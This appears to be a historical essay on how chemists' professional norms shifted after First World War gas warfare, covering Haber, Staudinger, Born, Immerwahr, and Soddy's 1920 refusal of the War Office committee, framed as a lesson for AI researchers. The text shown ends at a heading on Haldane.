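# How a Scientific Field's Norms Change After Its First Catastrophic Military Use: Chemists After Poison Gas, and AI Researchers

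## Gas in the First World War and how to measure a profession's norms

Chemical warfare, the use of toxic substances to kill, injure or disable people in war, was first practised on a large scale in the First World War. Chemists from universities and industry in all the major belligerent countries looked for poisons, worked out how to manufacture them by the ton, and sometimes supervised their release at the front. Schummer (2018), in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, calls this the largest engagement of scientists in warfare up to that time. Over the following eighty years, chemists defended the weapon, refused to work on it, lobbied for it and eventually helped to outlaw it. Their profession therefore offers an unusually long record of how a field's idea of acceptable work changes after that work has killed large numbers of people. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued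 about military uses of their systems since at least 2018, and may one day face a similar situation.

### Ypres, 22 April 1915

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug into trenches that neither side could break through. French troops had fired tear-gas grenades in August, and the Germans had used irritant shells that autumn, to almost no effect. Fritz Haber, the physical chemist who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Berlin, then proposed chlorine, a lethal gas heavier than air that would sink into the enemy's trenches. According to Friedrich and James's *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (2017), he would have preferred to fire it in shells, but the army wanted to save ammunition, so he settled for releasing it from steel cylinders when the wind was favourable.

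On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German gas troops released chlorine along about six kilometres of front. Schummer puts the quantity at about 168 tons; Friedrich and James give 150. The German official history, part of which Humphries and Maker published in English as *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915* (2007), describes the attack almost minute by minute. At six in the evening a white-yellow wall of gas began to move towards two French divisions, and the German infantry followed 15 minutes later. One German division met no resistance and had taken its objective, the hills near Pilkem, by 6.40. Near Steenstraate, where the release partly failed, the attackers advanced slowly and suffered heavy casualties. The Germans took 1,800 unwounded French prisoners and 51 guns that day, but they had no reserves to push through the gap. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the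 general staff, had doubted the weapon and refused the local command's request for an extra division.

Allied propaganda put the toll at 5,000 dead and 10,000 wounded. Historians now generally regard those numbers as exaggerated, as Schmidt notes in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017). Friedrich and James give a reported toll of about 1,000 killed and 5,000 injured, and Schummer writes only of hundreds of dead. The lower figures are easier to believe because the gas failed on parts of the front and many French soldiers ran, some before the cloud arrived. A high number was also useful to the Allies, since newspaper accounts of the gassed men fed anti-German feeling, which in Schmidt's view helped officials justify retaliating with gas. Hughes (2015) still repeated the Allied figure in the *Independent* on the centenary of the attack.

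### From chlorine to mustard gas

Haber took the method to the Eastern Front in May 1915, where it killed thousands of Russian soldiers, according to Schummer. The British released chlorine at Loos in September, and the wind blew some of it back over their own troops. By December the Germans were adding phosgene on the Western Front, and the British soon copied them. Phosgene is much more toxic than chlorine and smells of hay. It forms hydrochloric acid in the airways and dissolves lung tissue over several days.

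Gas clouds depended too much on the weather, so the armies switched to shells. By the armistice, according to Friedrich and James, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition the Germans fired, 35 per cent of the French, 25 per cent of the British and 20 per cent of the American.

In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid despite its name. It soaks through clothing, raises severe blisters about a day after it touches the skin, and stays dangerous on the ground long after a bombardment. A mask protects the lungs and eyes but not the rest of the body. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, attributes to mustard gas more than 80 per cent of some 186,000 British gas casualties, with a death rate of about 2.6 per cent. Defenders of gas would use low death rates like this to argue their case. Haber's doubts about introducing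 mustard gas were strategic rather than moral. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff that it made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies caught up. The French were producing it by July 1918.

Nobody knows how many people gas killed. The usual totals, which Friedrich and James take from Augustin Prentiss's 1937 treatise, are about 90,000 dead and 1.3 million injured. Schummer cites an estimate of 300,000 dead and about a million injured, while Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, puts all the victims together at half a million. Schummer gives good reasons for such large disagreements. Many shells held explosive as well as poison, and it was hard to tell which had killed a man. Some victims died weeks later, or years later of cancer. Epidemics killed soldiers whom gas had weakened, and hospital staff had little time to establish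 causes of death. The statistics barely cover Eastern and Southern Europe or the Middle East, where victims rarely had masks.

Most of these errors would make the count of deaths too low, so 90,000 looks more like a minimum than a best estimate. The count of injured may be too high. Fitzgerald describes a platoon of machine gunners who came to an aid station holding their stomachs, some of them vomiting, although no gas had touched them. But even 300,000 deaths would be only about three per cent of the roughly nine million soldiers who died in the war, so the number of dead alone cannot explain the revulsion that followed.

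### The Hague rules and the cylinder loophole

International law already restricted the use of poison when the war began. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed in a declaration not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Article 23(a) of a separate convention on land warfare, adopted the same year and renewed in 1907, prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons". All the major belligerents had accepted these rules before 1914, except that the United States never signed the declaration on gas.

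The declaration had three gaps, as Schmidt explains. It did not clearly cover irritants, and it did not cover gas delivered without a projectile or shells that scattered metal fragments along with their gas. The gas at Ypres came from cylinders, which are not projectiles, so the Germans could say that the attack did not violate the declaration. They still made this claim in their official history in 1931. Even the British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told King George V on 26 April 1915 that the use of gas was perhaps not a breach of the literal terms, since the gas apparently came from cylinders.

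That reading doesn't get around Article 23(a), which bans poison however it is delivered. But it was open to dispute whether a gas cloud counted as "poison". In his account of the legal debate in the 2017 volume *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, Miloš Vec found that pre-war jurists, when they explained the word at all, mostly had poisoned wells and food in mind. The French scholar Frantz Despagnet, unusually, compared poisoned air to poisoned water in 1905. German apologists also argued that the declaration did not apply because Turkey had not signed it. The Hague texts bound their parties only as long as every country in the war was a party.

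Hardly anyone pressed these questions, which a court might have settled. Vec found very little official protest after Ypres, and none from France. The clearest objection came from the International Committee of the Red Cross in February 1918, and the Allies replied that their own use of gas was a reprisal. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, at first called asphyxiating gas "contrary to the rules and usages of war". He then sent two scientists to France to identify the gas. When one of them, the chemist Herbert Baker, reported back, Kitchener told him to "do his damnedest" so that Britain could soon retaliate.

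### Why masks served attack as well as defence

Some of the work on gas masks was blameless, but defensive research, meaning work on masks, detection and treatment, also requires scientists to make and study the weapon, because they have to test a filter on the poison it is meant to stop. At Haber's institute, one task quickly led to the other. Its first assignment after Ypres was protection against gas. In November 1915 it gained a department that studied enemy poisons and developed new ones, and later in the war the mask designers tested their prototypes against that department's poisons.

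Masks also had a direct use in attack. Schummer describes how artillery poisoned a stretch of enemy trench and assault troops in masks then advanced into it, which meant that an army's masks had to stop its own gases as well as the enemy's. Each better filter also sent chemists on the other side looking for a way round it. The Germans fired arsenic compounds as fine particles that could pass through a filter and irritate a man until he pulled off his mask, and they fired lethal gas at the same time. (This worked less well in the field than on paper, because the shells did not break the compounds up finely enough.)

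The American programme began with masks too. It started in the Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency that knew about noxious gases and breathing apparatus. The Bureau's 1919 *Bulletin 178-A War Gas Investigations* describes work that began as a search for the best type of gas mask and expanded to include poisonous gases, gas shells, gas bombs and flame throwers.

### How many chemists took part

Haber's institute grew from fewer than 20 employees in 1914 to close to 2,000 in 1918. In September 1917, only roughly 150 of its about 1,500 staff were scientists and engineers. Most of the rest were women in support jobs, and the largest group of technical staff checked the production of masks. Schummer estimates that about 1,000 German scientists eventually worked on chemical warfare, most of them in industry. Industry could switch to this work easily because so much of the material was dual use.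 Chlorine disinfected drinking water, and dye makers used phosgene as an intermediate.

How the institute switched to military work matters more for the question of norms than the size of the switch. Friedrich and James write that the institute turned to military projects "surprisingly smoothly and without noticeable resistance". The foundation that had paid for the institute complained only mildly. Otto Hahn and James Franck, both later Nobel laureates, exposed themselves to phosgene in test chambers to try out masks.

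The French government militarised departments at 16 leading medical schools and institutes, Fitzgerald reports, and the British armed forces enlisted scientists at universities including Oxford, Cambridge and University College London. In the United States the initiative came from civilians. Van H. Manning, the director of the Bureau of Mines, offered his agency's services in February 1917, two months before the country entered the war, and his recruiters visited universities and companies. Within two months, according to the Science History Institute's magazine Distillations, they had offers of materials and research support from 118 chemists.

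Those were only offers. A wartime *Report to the Secretary of the Interior* counts fifty paid investigators on 1 July 1917. The bureau's research staff later grew to more than 700 chemists, and by July 1918, when the army's new Chemical Warfare Service (CWS) took over, the programme involved more than 1,900 scientists and technicians. Fitzgerald puts the total for both sides at more than 5,500 university-trained people.

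Head counts like these are weak evidence of conviction, because they don't distinguish chemists who loved the work from those who disliked it but did it anyway. Haber and many others volunteered, but some chemists were in uniform and had orders, and from early 1917 Haber's whole institute was under military command.

### Four measures of a norm

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should or should not do, backed by approval or disapproval. Since nobody can observe an expectation directly, a historian has to work from its traces. For a scientific profession, four are worth following over time:

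- what members say in public, in lectures, articles and open letters;
- what work they accept or refuse, which is probably the most telling evidence and the worst documented, because a chemist who quietly stays with dyes leaves no file behind;
- what their professional societies lobby for;
- what law and state practice allow, which takes in both the text of treaties and the conduct of armies.

Public statements, scientists' job choices, professional societies' positions and government policy can move in different directions because different people control them and face different pressures. Signing a statement takes little sacrifice, but turning down a job means giving up a salary. A society has to consider its members' jobs as well as their consciences, and a government worries about what its enemies are doing.

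The war years already show such a split. In April 1915 treaties banned poison, though with gaps, yet by the end of the year Germany, France and Britain were all using it. Chemists were willing to work on gas because their armies were using it, despite the treaties. What they would say and accept after the war could differ from what they had done during it, and two of Germany's best-known chemists came to opposite conclusions.

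## Germany: Haber defended gas and Staudinger condemned it

Hermann Staudinger was a German organic chemist who had held a chair in Zurich, in neutral Switzerland, since 1912. He later won a Nobel Prize for showing that rubber, starch and plastics consist of very long chain molecules. In 1917 he published an essay predicting that Germany would lose the war because the Entente, the alliance around Britain and France, had more industry. He called for a negotiated peace as soon as possible. After the United States entered the war, he made the same appeal in a long letter to the German military leadership.

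The prediction fitted a calculation he published that year in the pacifist journal *Die Friedens-Warte*. He estimated how much mechanical work each country got from its coal. By his figures, the United States got 179 million horsepower-years in 1912, slightly more than Germany and Britain combined. This was not yet an objection to gas, since a general who approved of the weapon could have accepted the figures and still wanted peace.

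### Staudinger's Red Cross article of 1919

Staudinger's public warning about gas came after the armistice. The Red Cross's review, the *Revue internationale de la Croix-Rouge*, printed it in French on 15 May 1919, six weeks before Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. Staudinger began *La technique moderne et la guerre* ("Modern technology and war") by recalling the Red Cross's early 1918 appeal against gas. He wrote that nobody had listened to it and that most of its readers had probably forgotten it.

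He then argued that technology had changed what war is. For most of history people had little more than their own muscle power. World coal production rose from 137 million tonnes in 1860 to 1,300 million in 1913. Coal gave the average German about a sixth of a horsepower in 1871 and one and a fifth by 1912.

Staudinger thought this had removed the old justification for war. Peoples once fought for land because they had no other way to expand their livelihood, but chemical fertiliser had almost doubled the German wheat harvest per hectare between 1880 and 1913. Life had become easier as the population grew, so he concluded that the struggle for existence could not be the true cause of the war.

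Staudinger argued that coal had also removed the old limits on destruction. The defenders of a besieged town never had much boiling oil to pour on their attackers, but flamethrowers drew on an almost inexhaustible supply. Even in 1870, poisons were too rare to use in war. Now phosgene was a cheap compound of carbon monoxide and chlorine, and an industry that had produced millions of tonnes of explosives could just as easily produce millions of tonnes of phosgene. He thought that even the weakest country could make such weapons but that none could protect itself with them, so military defence in the traditional sense had become an illusion. In his view, only a moral awakening could save Europe, and trust would have to replace armaments.

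He was right that ordinary chemical plants could make poison gas, and this dual use has complicated every later attempt at a ban. He exaggerated how easily a weak country could do it, and in 1925 he limited the claim to countries with a chemical industry. He also wondered in a footnote whether gas injuries at the front had caused the recent influenza epidemic, but there is no good evidence that they did.

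The article is also milder than its reputation suggests. Staudinger warned that the horror of the next war would be hard to imagine if scientists and technicians kept looking for new gases and explosives, but he did not ask them to stop. He asked only that the Red Cross repeat its warning about gas. In a memorandum to Haber, quoted in TU Freiberg's *A Woman Says No*, he described the chemist's duty as drawing attention to the dangers of modern technology. A duty to warn is a much weaker norm than a duty to refuse weapons work, because a chemist could fulfill it without giving up a contract.

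### Haber's charge of disloyalty

Haber attacked Staudinger for his writings about the war and accused him of harming Germany. Staudinger in turn criticised Haber for his part in the gas programme.

The 1919 article gives the charge little support. Staudinger did not mention Haber, Ypres, or who had used lethal gas first, and he noted that both armies had used mustard gas. But Haber had personal reasons to be sensitive. He expected the Allies to put him on their list of war criminals, and in August 1919 he left for Switzerland. The Allies could now quote a German professor who had condemned gas in French, in a review with an international readership.

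One word in the French text made this worse, because Haber feared a trial. Staudinger appeared to say there that poison would have been out of reach in earlier wars even if this "criminal thought" had occurred to a commander. He complained six years later that he had written *unheilvoll* (disastrous or ominous) in German and that the translator had turned it into *criminelle*.

In his accusation, Haber questioned Staudinger's loyalty without answering his argument about the future of war. Haber made his case for gas in his speeches.

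### What Haber told the officers and the Reichstag

On 11 November 1920, the second anniversary of the armistice, Haber spoke to the officers of the defence ministry in Berlin. He published the speech in *Fünf Vorträge aus den Jahren 1920–1923* ("Five lectures", 1924). He evidently changed it before publication, since the printed text disputes a claim in Victor Lefebure's *The Riddle of the Rhine*, which came out in 1921.

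Haber spent most of the speech complaining about poor preparation. Before the war, he said, the general, the scholar and the engineer had lived in the same house and greeted each other on the stairs, but had never exchanged ideas. As a result, nobody had foreseen that modern firepower would favour the defender, whom a moderately thick bank of earth was enough to protect. Haber presented gas as the remedy because it could reach people whom "flying pieces of iron" could not.

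Haber turned to the moral objection only after this, and he attributed it to unfamiliarity. He said that knights had despised men with firearms, and that soldiers who fired steel now felt the same about men who used chemicals. He thought a correct judgement would prevail in time. In these speeches and elsewhere, he defended gas by appealing to duty to country, the division of labour between scientists and generals, and the claim that gas was no crueller than other weapons.

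TU Freiberg quotes Haber as saying that a scientist serves humanity in peacetime and the fatherland in wartime. In 1920 he named Archimedes as his model for this. Schummer objects that a moral duty to one's nation is a contradiction in terms, because morality requires impartiality and patriotism favours one group.

That is too quick, because plenty of moral philosophers accept special duties to one's children or fellow citizens, so long as anybody else in the same position would have them too. Schummer's better argument uses Kant's test, which asks whether one could want everyone to follow the same rule. Haber's rule would have to allow chemists everywhere, not just Germans, to invent poison gas for their own countries. The British acted on that rule when they released chlorine at Loos, five months after Ypres. According to Schummer, Haber was fully aware that his programme would start an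 arms race that no side could leave without risking defeat.

The appeal to duty also rests on the assumption that gas helped Germany. Susanne Kiewitz judges in *Haber, Fritz* (1914-1918-online, 2017) that its overall strategic value was low. Haber couldn't have known that in April 1915, but he could have guessed that French and British chemists would be able to develop gas weapons too.

Haber said that he had never concerned himself with the Hague rules, because interpreting them was Falkenhayn's responsibility. His conduct fits this account. He had first wanted to use shells, so he did not choose cylinders to exploit the legal loophole.

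But the excuse assumes that scientist and commander had separate roles, and Haber had done more than anyone to merge them. He proposed the weapon, joined the staff of the gas troops, supervised the release at Ypres and held a post in the war ministry. The legal argument over Ypres also depended partly on technical facts that a chemist knew better than a general. Schummer replies that everyone shares responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of his actions, whoever gives the final order, and that is hard to dispute in Haber's case.

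**Haber argued that gas was no crueller than shells.** He used the humane-weapon argument, which holds that gas is less cruel because a smaller share of its casualties die, and added that gas did not mutilate. He admitted that there were no statistics yet on later illness, but said he knew of nothing to suggest that it was common.

The death rate was indeed low, at least for troops who had masks. Haber's point about later illness was weaker, because he treated missing data as evidence in his favor. Mustard gas, for example, was later found to cause cancer.

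A bigger difficulty is that Haber himself said gas was meant to reach men behind earthworks. Without gas, these men would often have escaped injury altogether rather than suffered a shell wound, which was more likely to be fatal than gassing. Armies also used gas in addition to artillery, not instead of it.

Later in the speech, in a passage that the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front* gives in English, Haber praised the effect of gas on the mind. He said that every new smell or taste troubled the soldier and tested his moral strength just when he needed all of it for the fight. This may well be correct, but it sits oddly with the claim that gas was humane. According to Schummer, Haber had also defended gas as humane during the war for nearly the opposite reason, that its devastating effect would bring a quick German victory and so save lives, but the war went on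 for three and a half years after Ypres.

On 1 October 1923, Haber told a committee of inquiry of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that people had greatly exaggerated the physical effect of the chlorine cloud. He said that during a large field test he had carelessly walked into a cloud without protection and could not find his way out, but that his severe symptoms disappeared completely after a few days. This is weak evidence, because only people who survived the gas could give such an account.

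Haber also told the officers that British and American experts, and French officers he had spoken to, agreed with him about the scientific facts. They probably did, but most of them had worked on gas themselves, so their agreement is better evidence of what specialists thought than of whether they were right.

### How far Schummer's verdict reaches

Schummer holds that all research into new weapons, not just Haber's, is wrong, whether one judges actions by their consequences or by duties. He argues that knowledge of a powerful weapon always leaks, so its inventor shares responsibility for every later use, including by enemies and terrorists. He says one need not be a pacifist to accept this, since a person can support using existing weapons in some wars and still oppose inventing new ones.

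One objection to blaming the inventor is that somebody else would have invented the weapon anyway. Schummer compares this to robbing an unconscious man in the street because the next passer-by would do it. The comparison undercuts the thief's claim to be innocent, but it is weaker if actions are judged by their consequences, because then the difference one person makes is what counts. If a rival would have had the same gas a month later, the inventor has added a month of harm, and perhaps prevented some.

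This objection helps Haber less than it would help most weapons researchers. Schummer credits him with linking university science, industry, the army and the government almost single-handedly, and Falkenhayn doubted the weapon even as he allowed it. Nobody can say whether another chemist would have persuaded the army to release chlorine in 1915. Schummer's case against weapons research also doesn't apply to people who only manufacture an existing weapon, though they can still be blamed for its use. Unlike Haber's attack, Britain's first chlorine attack falls partly under that exemption.

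### Staudinger's second thoughts

In his 1925 *Rapport technique sur la guerre chimique*, Staudinger wrote that poison gas was no more inhumane than older methods of fighting, if moral considerations had any place in the matter, and that a special ban on it was no longer justifiable. These views fit poorly with his reputation as a critic of gas warfare.

His reasons followed partly from the 1919 argument. The same industry made explosives and poisons from the same coal, and he considered explosives at least as dangerous, so he thought singling out gas distracted people from the larger question of what technology had done to war. He also doubted that a ban could succeed, because almost all the great powers had set up laboratories for gas warfare. He did want a convention against attacks behind the front, whether with gas or any other weapon, because women and children would be the main victims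 there. He still believed that frontiers no longer protected anyone and that the remedy was international organisation.

The rest of the change came from what Staudinger took to be new evidence. He cited the published casualty statistics, which had also impressed other specialists. Much of his information came from a Dr Schmutz, who directed a gas section in Zurich, and he took toxicity figures from Haber's lectures. He himself noted that the English-language literature was almost entirely in favour of chemical warfare. So the best-known critic of gas among German chemists had come to depend on its practitioners for his facts. Most outsiders who want to discuss a weapon competently will depend on its makers in the same way, because the makers have the data.

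Staudinger attributed the contrast with his earlier article to the mistranslated word, but that can't be the whole explanation. The 1919 text also called poison an appalling weapon and ended with a plea to the Red Cross to warn against gas in particular. A year after the second report, he moved to a chair at Freiburg, in Germany. The report itself sufficiently explains the contrast, so it would be unfair to assume a worse motive connected to the move.

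Haber, meanwhile, seemed to move the other way. A July 1926 news cable from Berlin, preserved in New Zealand's Papers Past archive as *German Items*, described him denouncing both poison gas and war in general before the Inter-Parliamentary Union, "in the role of Satan rebuking sin". A short cable is thin evidence, and Haber was secretly helping the German army continue gas research during these years. He could still have been sincere, because someone who thinks gas is no worse than shells can condemn all war without retracting anything he has said about gas. By the mid-1920s, the two men's public positions were closer than their quarrel would suggest.

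### Born and Immerwahr

The physicist Max Born is the clearest case of a scientist refusing on grounds of conscience to do military research. In his memoir, published in German in 1975, he says he turned down all offers to join the gas programme. He developed radio equipment for aircraft instead.

The story is limited as evidence because Born himself told it long after the event, when opinion had turned against gas and he had become a public opponent of nuclear weapons. It is also limited because he objected only to working on gas, and he could refuse without much sacrifice because the army had other uses for a physicist. Still, his case makes it harder to believe that Haber's recruits had no choice, including physicists such as James Franck and Gustav Hertz, who joined the gas troops.

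The army expressed its distaste more openly. Friedrich and James report that much of the high command at first detested chemical weapons out of scruple or a sense of chivalry, which they call a curious substitute for obeying the spirit of the Hague rules. This distaste did not last. General Berthold von Deimling, who commanded at Ypres, justified himself in his memoirs by writing that war is self-defence and knows no rules.

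Clara Immerwahr, Haber's wife, is much better known today than Born or Deimling. She had a doctorate in chemistry. In early May 1915, shortly after the attack at Ypres, she shot herself with Haber's service weapon. In the popular account, she killed herself in protest. TU Freiberg says she begged Haber to abandon the project and called poison gas a perversion of science. The University of Stuttgart quotes the same phrase without saying where she spoke or wrote it.

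No farewell letter survives, and the evidence that her suicide was a protest is circumstantial. She had other reasons for despair. Her marriage was unhappy and her own scientific work had stopped long before, while her husband flourished in uniform and was close to Charlotte Nathan, whom he married in 1917. She may well have hated the gas work too, but historians disagree about how much that contributed to her suicide, and the surviving sources probably can't settle the question. Whatever her motive, her death is certainly weak evidence about the profession's norms, and her husband's colleagues carried on with the gas work.

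### Whom the profession rewarded

In the autumn of 1919, while Haber still feared prosecution, the Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Some contemporaries called it a prize for chemical warfare. Schummer largely agrees, because most of the ammonia made during the war went into explosives.

Haber's lectures support that part of the complaint. His ammonia process supplied both fertiliser and munitions. When he accepted the prize in 1920, he spoke of fertiliser and of a chemical industry that helps the farmer turn stones into bread. A few months later he told the officers that Germany would have had to end the war in spring 1915 if its chemists had not learned to turn ammonia into nitric acid for munitions, and that demand soon outgrew the ammonia from the coke ovens.

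Schummer wrongly adds that the hydrogen for the process came from electrolysis of salt water, which produced equal amounts of chlorine for use as poison gas. In the prize lecture, Haber explained that his laboratory had used electrolytic hydrogen but that the manufacturer, BASF, had replaced it with hydrogen from water gas. Water gas is made from steam and hot coke, and making it yields no chlorine.

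Haber was not the only prizewinner from the gas programme:

| Scientist | Part in gas warfare | Nobel Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Willstätter | gas masks | Chemistry 1915 |
| Fritz Haber | head of the German programme | Chemistry 1918 |
| Walther Nernst | early irritant shells | Chemistry 1920 |
| Fritz Pregl | Austrian programme | Chemistry 1923 |
| James Franck and Gustav Hertz | Haber's unit | Physics 1925 |
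| Heinrich Wieland | Haber's unit, work on poisons | Chemistry 1927 |
| Otto Hahn | Haber's unit | Chemistry 1944 |

The prizes don't support Schummer's conclusion that many of these men received honours because of their war work. The committees cited research on plant pigments, electron collisions and nuclear fission, some of it done before the war. The list does show that gas work did not disqualify anyone.

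His claim is stronger outside the Nobel Prizes. The British chemist William Pope received a knighthood for his work on chemical warfare, which included a synthesis of mustard gas. When chemists founded the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry in 1919, they elected Charles Moureu, who had run the French programme for offensive gas weapons, as its first president. Pope succeeded him in 1922. The union's members presumably wanted good organisers with government connections, and several chemists had become that during four years of gas warfare.

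Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) describes the outrage after Ypres as immediate but brief, because the Entente was using gas itself within months. It dates the controversy about Haber to roughly the last third of the 150 years since his birth, which would put its beginning around 1970. His old institute in Berlin still bears his name. The only chemical society code of conduct that Schummer found mentioning chemical weapons was the German one, which condemned making them but not researching them.

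### The boycott punished Germans, not gas chemists

Allied scientists shunned German colleagues after the war, but this grew out of a quarrel that began before the gas attack at Ypres. In October 1914, six months before the attack, 93 prominent Germans signed a manifesto, "To the Civilized World", which denied that German troops had committed deliberate atrocities against Belgian civilians and declared solidarity with German militarism. Haber signed it, but Staudinger did not. According to 1914-1918-online's *Science and Technology*, Allied scientists angrily demanded that their academies expel the signatories, and German academies soon heard similar demands against foreigners.

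In July 1919 the Allies founded the International Research Council. Its statutes barred Germany and its wartime allies from membership for ten years, and the council also tried to keep German and Austrian scientists out of international congresses. An editors' note in Albert Einstein's published correspondence, next to a letter from Haber (1919), describes these terms.

The boycott excluded scientists for being German, whether or not they had worked on gas. It applied to Born, who had refused to do gas research, and to Haber, who had done it. Moureu and Pope had also worked on gas, but both presided over the chemists' union. A rule against gas research would have admitted Born and excluded the other three. Haber later led the effort to bring German chemists back into international science, and his record with gas did not prevent that.

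### What dissent cost Staudinger

For some years Staudinger seems to have suffered little for his stand beyond Haber's anger. He kept his post in Zurich and got the chair in Freiburg in 1926. Many chemists, including Wieland, rejected his theory of giant molecules in the 1920s, but for scientific reasons. They thought the substances he described were clusters of small molecules.

In 1934, under the Nazis, the rector of Freiburg, the philosopher Martin Heidegger, moved to have Staudinger dismissed. The case against him included his attitude during the First World War. The authorities later softened the penalty. According to *Hermann Staudinger*, by the Flemish chemical society KVCV, they forbade him to travel abroad and made him take part in war research. Schummer writes that there is no reported modern case of forced weapons research. If the Flemish account is accurate, Staudinger comes close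 to being one, though that account does not say what work he had to do.

He also adapted, becoming a patron member of the SS in 1935, which meant he gave it money. He stayed in Freiburg for the rest of his career and received his Nobel Prize in 1953.

In 1933 the new government ordered Haber's institute to dismiss its Jewish staff. Haber was also of Jewish descent. His war service would have protected his own position for a while, but he resigned and left the country. He died in Basel in January 1934, before Heidegger moved against Staudinger.

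## Britain: the War Office's request of 1920 and Soddy's refusal

In the autumn of 1920, two years after the war ended, the War Office, the ministry that ran the British army, invited chemists, physicists and medical scientists to become associate members of a new committee on chemical warfare. Frederick Soddy, professor of chemistry at Oxford, refused and immediately explained why in a letter that the scientific weekly Nature (1920) printed on 4 November. Max Born, who had refused gas work in the middle of the war, described his refusal decades later.

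People were likely to listen to Soddy. He and Ernest Rutherford had worked out that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements, and Soddy had named isotopes. Cruickshank (1979), in *Soddy at Oxford*, writes that the scientific world regarded him as great before the war.

### Three refusals with three different reasons

According to Soddy's letter, the committee was to develop "both the offensive and defensive aspects of chemical warfare" as fully as possible. Each member had to sign a statement that he had read the Official Secrets Act and would abide by it. The War Office planned to pass purely scientific research to universities wherever it could.

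The invitation came with a list of more than sixty associate members, most of them well known. Soddy admitted that such a list was a powerful inducement to anyone content to follow his more influential colleagues, and then noticed that his own name was on it.

Soddy objected to making secret gas research a normal part of peacetime life without first asking the universities. He had no complaint about what scientists had done during the war, when an enemy attack had forced the army to protect itself and reply. But scientists would have no control over how the army used their work, and he feared they would be reduced to "mere agents". Unlike doctors, they had no professional bodies strong enough to dictate the purposes of their work. He would not join until the universities and the unions of scientific workers had settled what their position should be.

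Soddy's refusal was narrower than people usually remember. Most of the objections in his letter would no longer have applied if the universities had all voted for gas research, although he did also say that universities stood for something higher than governments had yet expressed.

A. E. Boycott, a pathologist at University College London who had worked on gas experiments himself, went much further a week later. He called the project wicked and said that supporting it in any way would make him unfit to teach the young. He also thought it would fail, because nobody intelligent enough to be useful would work wholeheartedly on finding new ways to kill people. Nor did he think a scientist could avoid complicity by working only on defence, since nobody can devise protection against an undiscovered poison. The wartime work on masks supports this last point, but a general could also use it to argue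 for seeking new poisons.

The chemist Alexander McKenzie also refused, in the 18 November issue of Nature, which opened with *Science and the Cenotaph* (1920), an editorial about how the country treated its scientists. McKenzie had served on the wartime gas committee and willingly helped to develop gas for attack, but he refused now because the war was over and nobody had yet recognised gas as a legitimate weapon. If it became one, he wrote, every nation would have to "cultivate this form of devilry" in self-defence.

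These three seem to be the only scientists who refused in print. It is unclear how many declined by private letter. Soddy wrote that 64 people were "stated already to have joined", but that number can't be taken as a count of acceptances, because it came from the War Office's own list. The list included McKenzie, who had to ask for his name to be removed.

### What the government and the press replied

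David Lloyd George, the prime minister, had to defend the committee in the House of Commons on 15 November. According to Hansard (1920), the official record of Parliament, he said the Cabinet had decided in March to raise the issue of gas warfare at the newly founded League of Nations, and in May that the armed forces should continue their research until the League announced its position. He said other countries were developing gas, including powerful ones outside the League, and Britain could not take unnecessary risks.

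This is preparedness, the view that a country must keep a weapon and the research behind it because an enemy may use it. Major Edwards, an MP, asked whether the other nations' actions didn't depend on Britain's. Lloyd George answered that the nations must march together, which described the problem fairly but gave no nation a reason to stop first.

The War Office used the same argument in December, when MPs asked whether the government was protecting the British dye industry in order to have gas factories ready for the next war. Its spokesman said he couldn't comment on the policy's purpose, but that firms could in most cases convert dye plant to making gas with very little difficulty, and that a highly developed chemical industry was of the greatest value to national defence (Hansard, 1920).

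The editorial in Nature suited neither side. The writer understood Soddy's objection but thought that the country would need a War Office until human nature improved, and that the War Office needed its own permanent scientific staff. University researchers could then choose whether to help. Much of the editorial was about pay and status. The writer complained that the army expected scientists to give their time for little more than expenses, while their real wages were falling towards "the starvation limit".

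Nature's scheme would have protected a dissenter like Boycott but would not have satisfied Soddy, who wanted scientists to decide collectively. A full-time staff would also have attracted people with no objection to the work, so objectors would have had even less influence over the work than they had in 1920.

In the same issue, the physicist Norman Campbell teased Soddy that if he wanted to stop the application of science to war, he should welcome the new committee, since nothing discourages research so efficiently as a large government committee of eminent persons. More seriously, Campbell argued that the more scientific war becomes, the harder it is to wage without scientists' consent, so scientists should develop weapons that only they can use. But consent gives scientists power only if they can withhold it together, and in 1920 they had no body that could organise this.

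The New York Evening Post was less friendly. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted its argument in January 1921 as *Scientists and Chemical Warfare*. The Post argued that scientists have the same obligation as everyone else to produce what people need, and no right to decide what people ought to need. Since men still believed in war, it said, they needed munitions. A scientist could campaign against gas as much as he liked, but he had a duty to supply his knowledge while his community needed poison. The Post added that nobody would applaud a surgeon for refusing to operate on a patient whose opinions he disliked.

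The surgeon is a bad comparison because a surgeon who refused would be denying help to the person on his table, whereas the gas chemist is helping one group to injure another. The Post's argument also has the same flaw as Haber's rule about the fatherland in wartime, since it binds the chemists on every side, and the Post applied it in peacetime too.

The same article reports that the National Union of Scientific Workers appointed a committee, as Soddy had asked, to consider how far scientists are justified in withholding their cooperation from the work of destruction. The union was an odd body to settle the matter. Younger scientists had founded it towards the end of the war, mainly to improve their pay and political influence, and many senior scientists distrusted it. It could advise its members, but it could not bind the eminent men whom the War Office was inviting. It gave up its trade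 union status in 1927.

### Haldane's defence of mustard gas

Winston Churchill, who led the War Office in 1919 as minister for war and air, supported the use of gas. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The struggle to ban chemical weaponry* quotes him as writing that year that he did not understand "this squeamishness about the use of gas". He thought it sheer affectation to tear a man open with a shell fragment and then hesitate to make his eyes water. But a scientist made the fullest British version of this argument.

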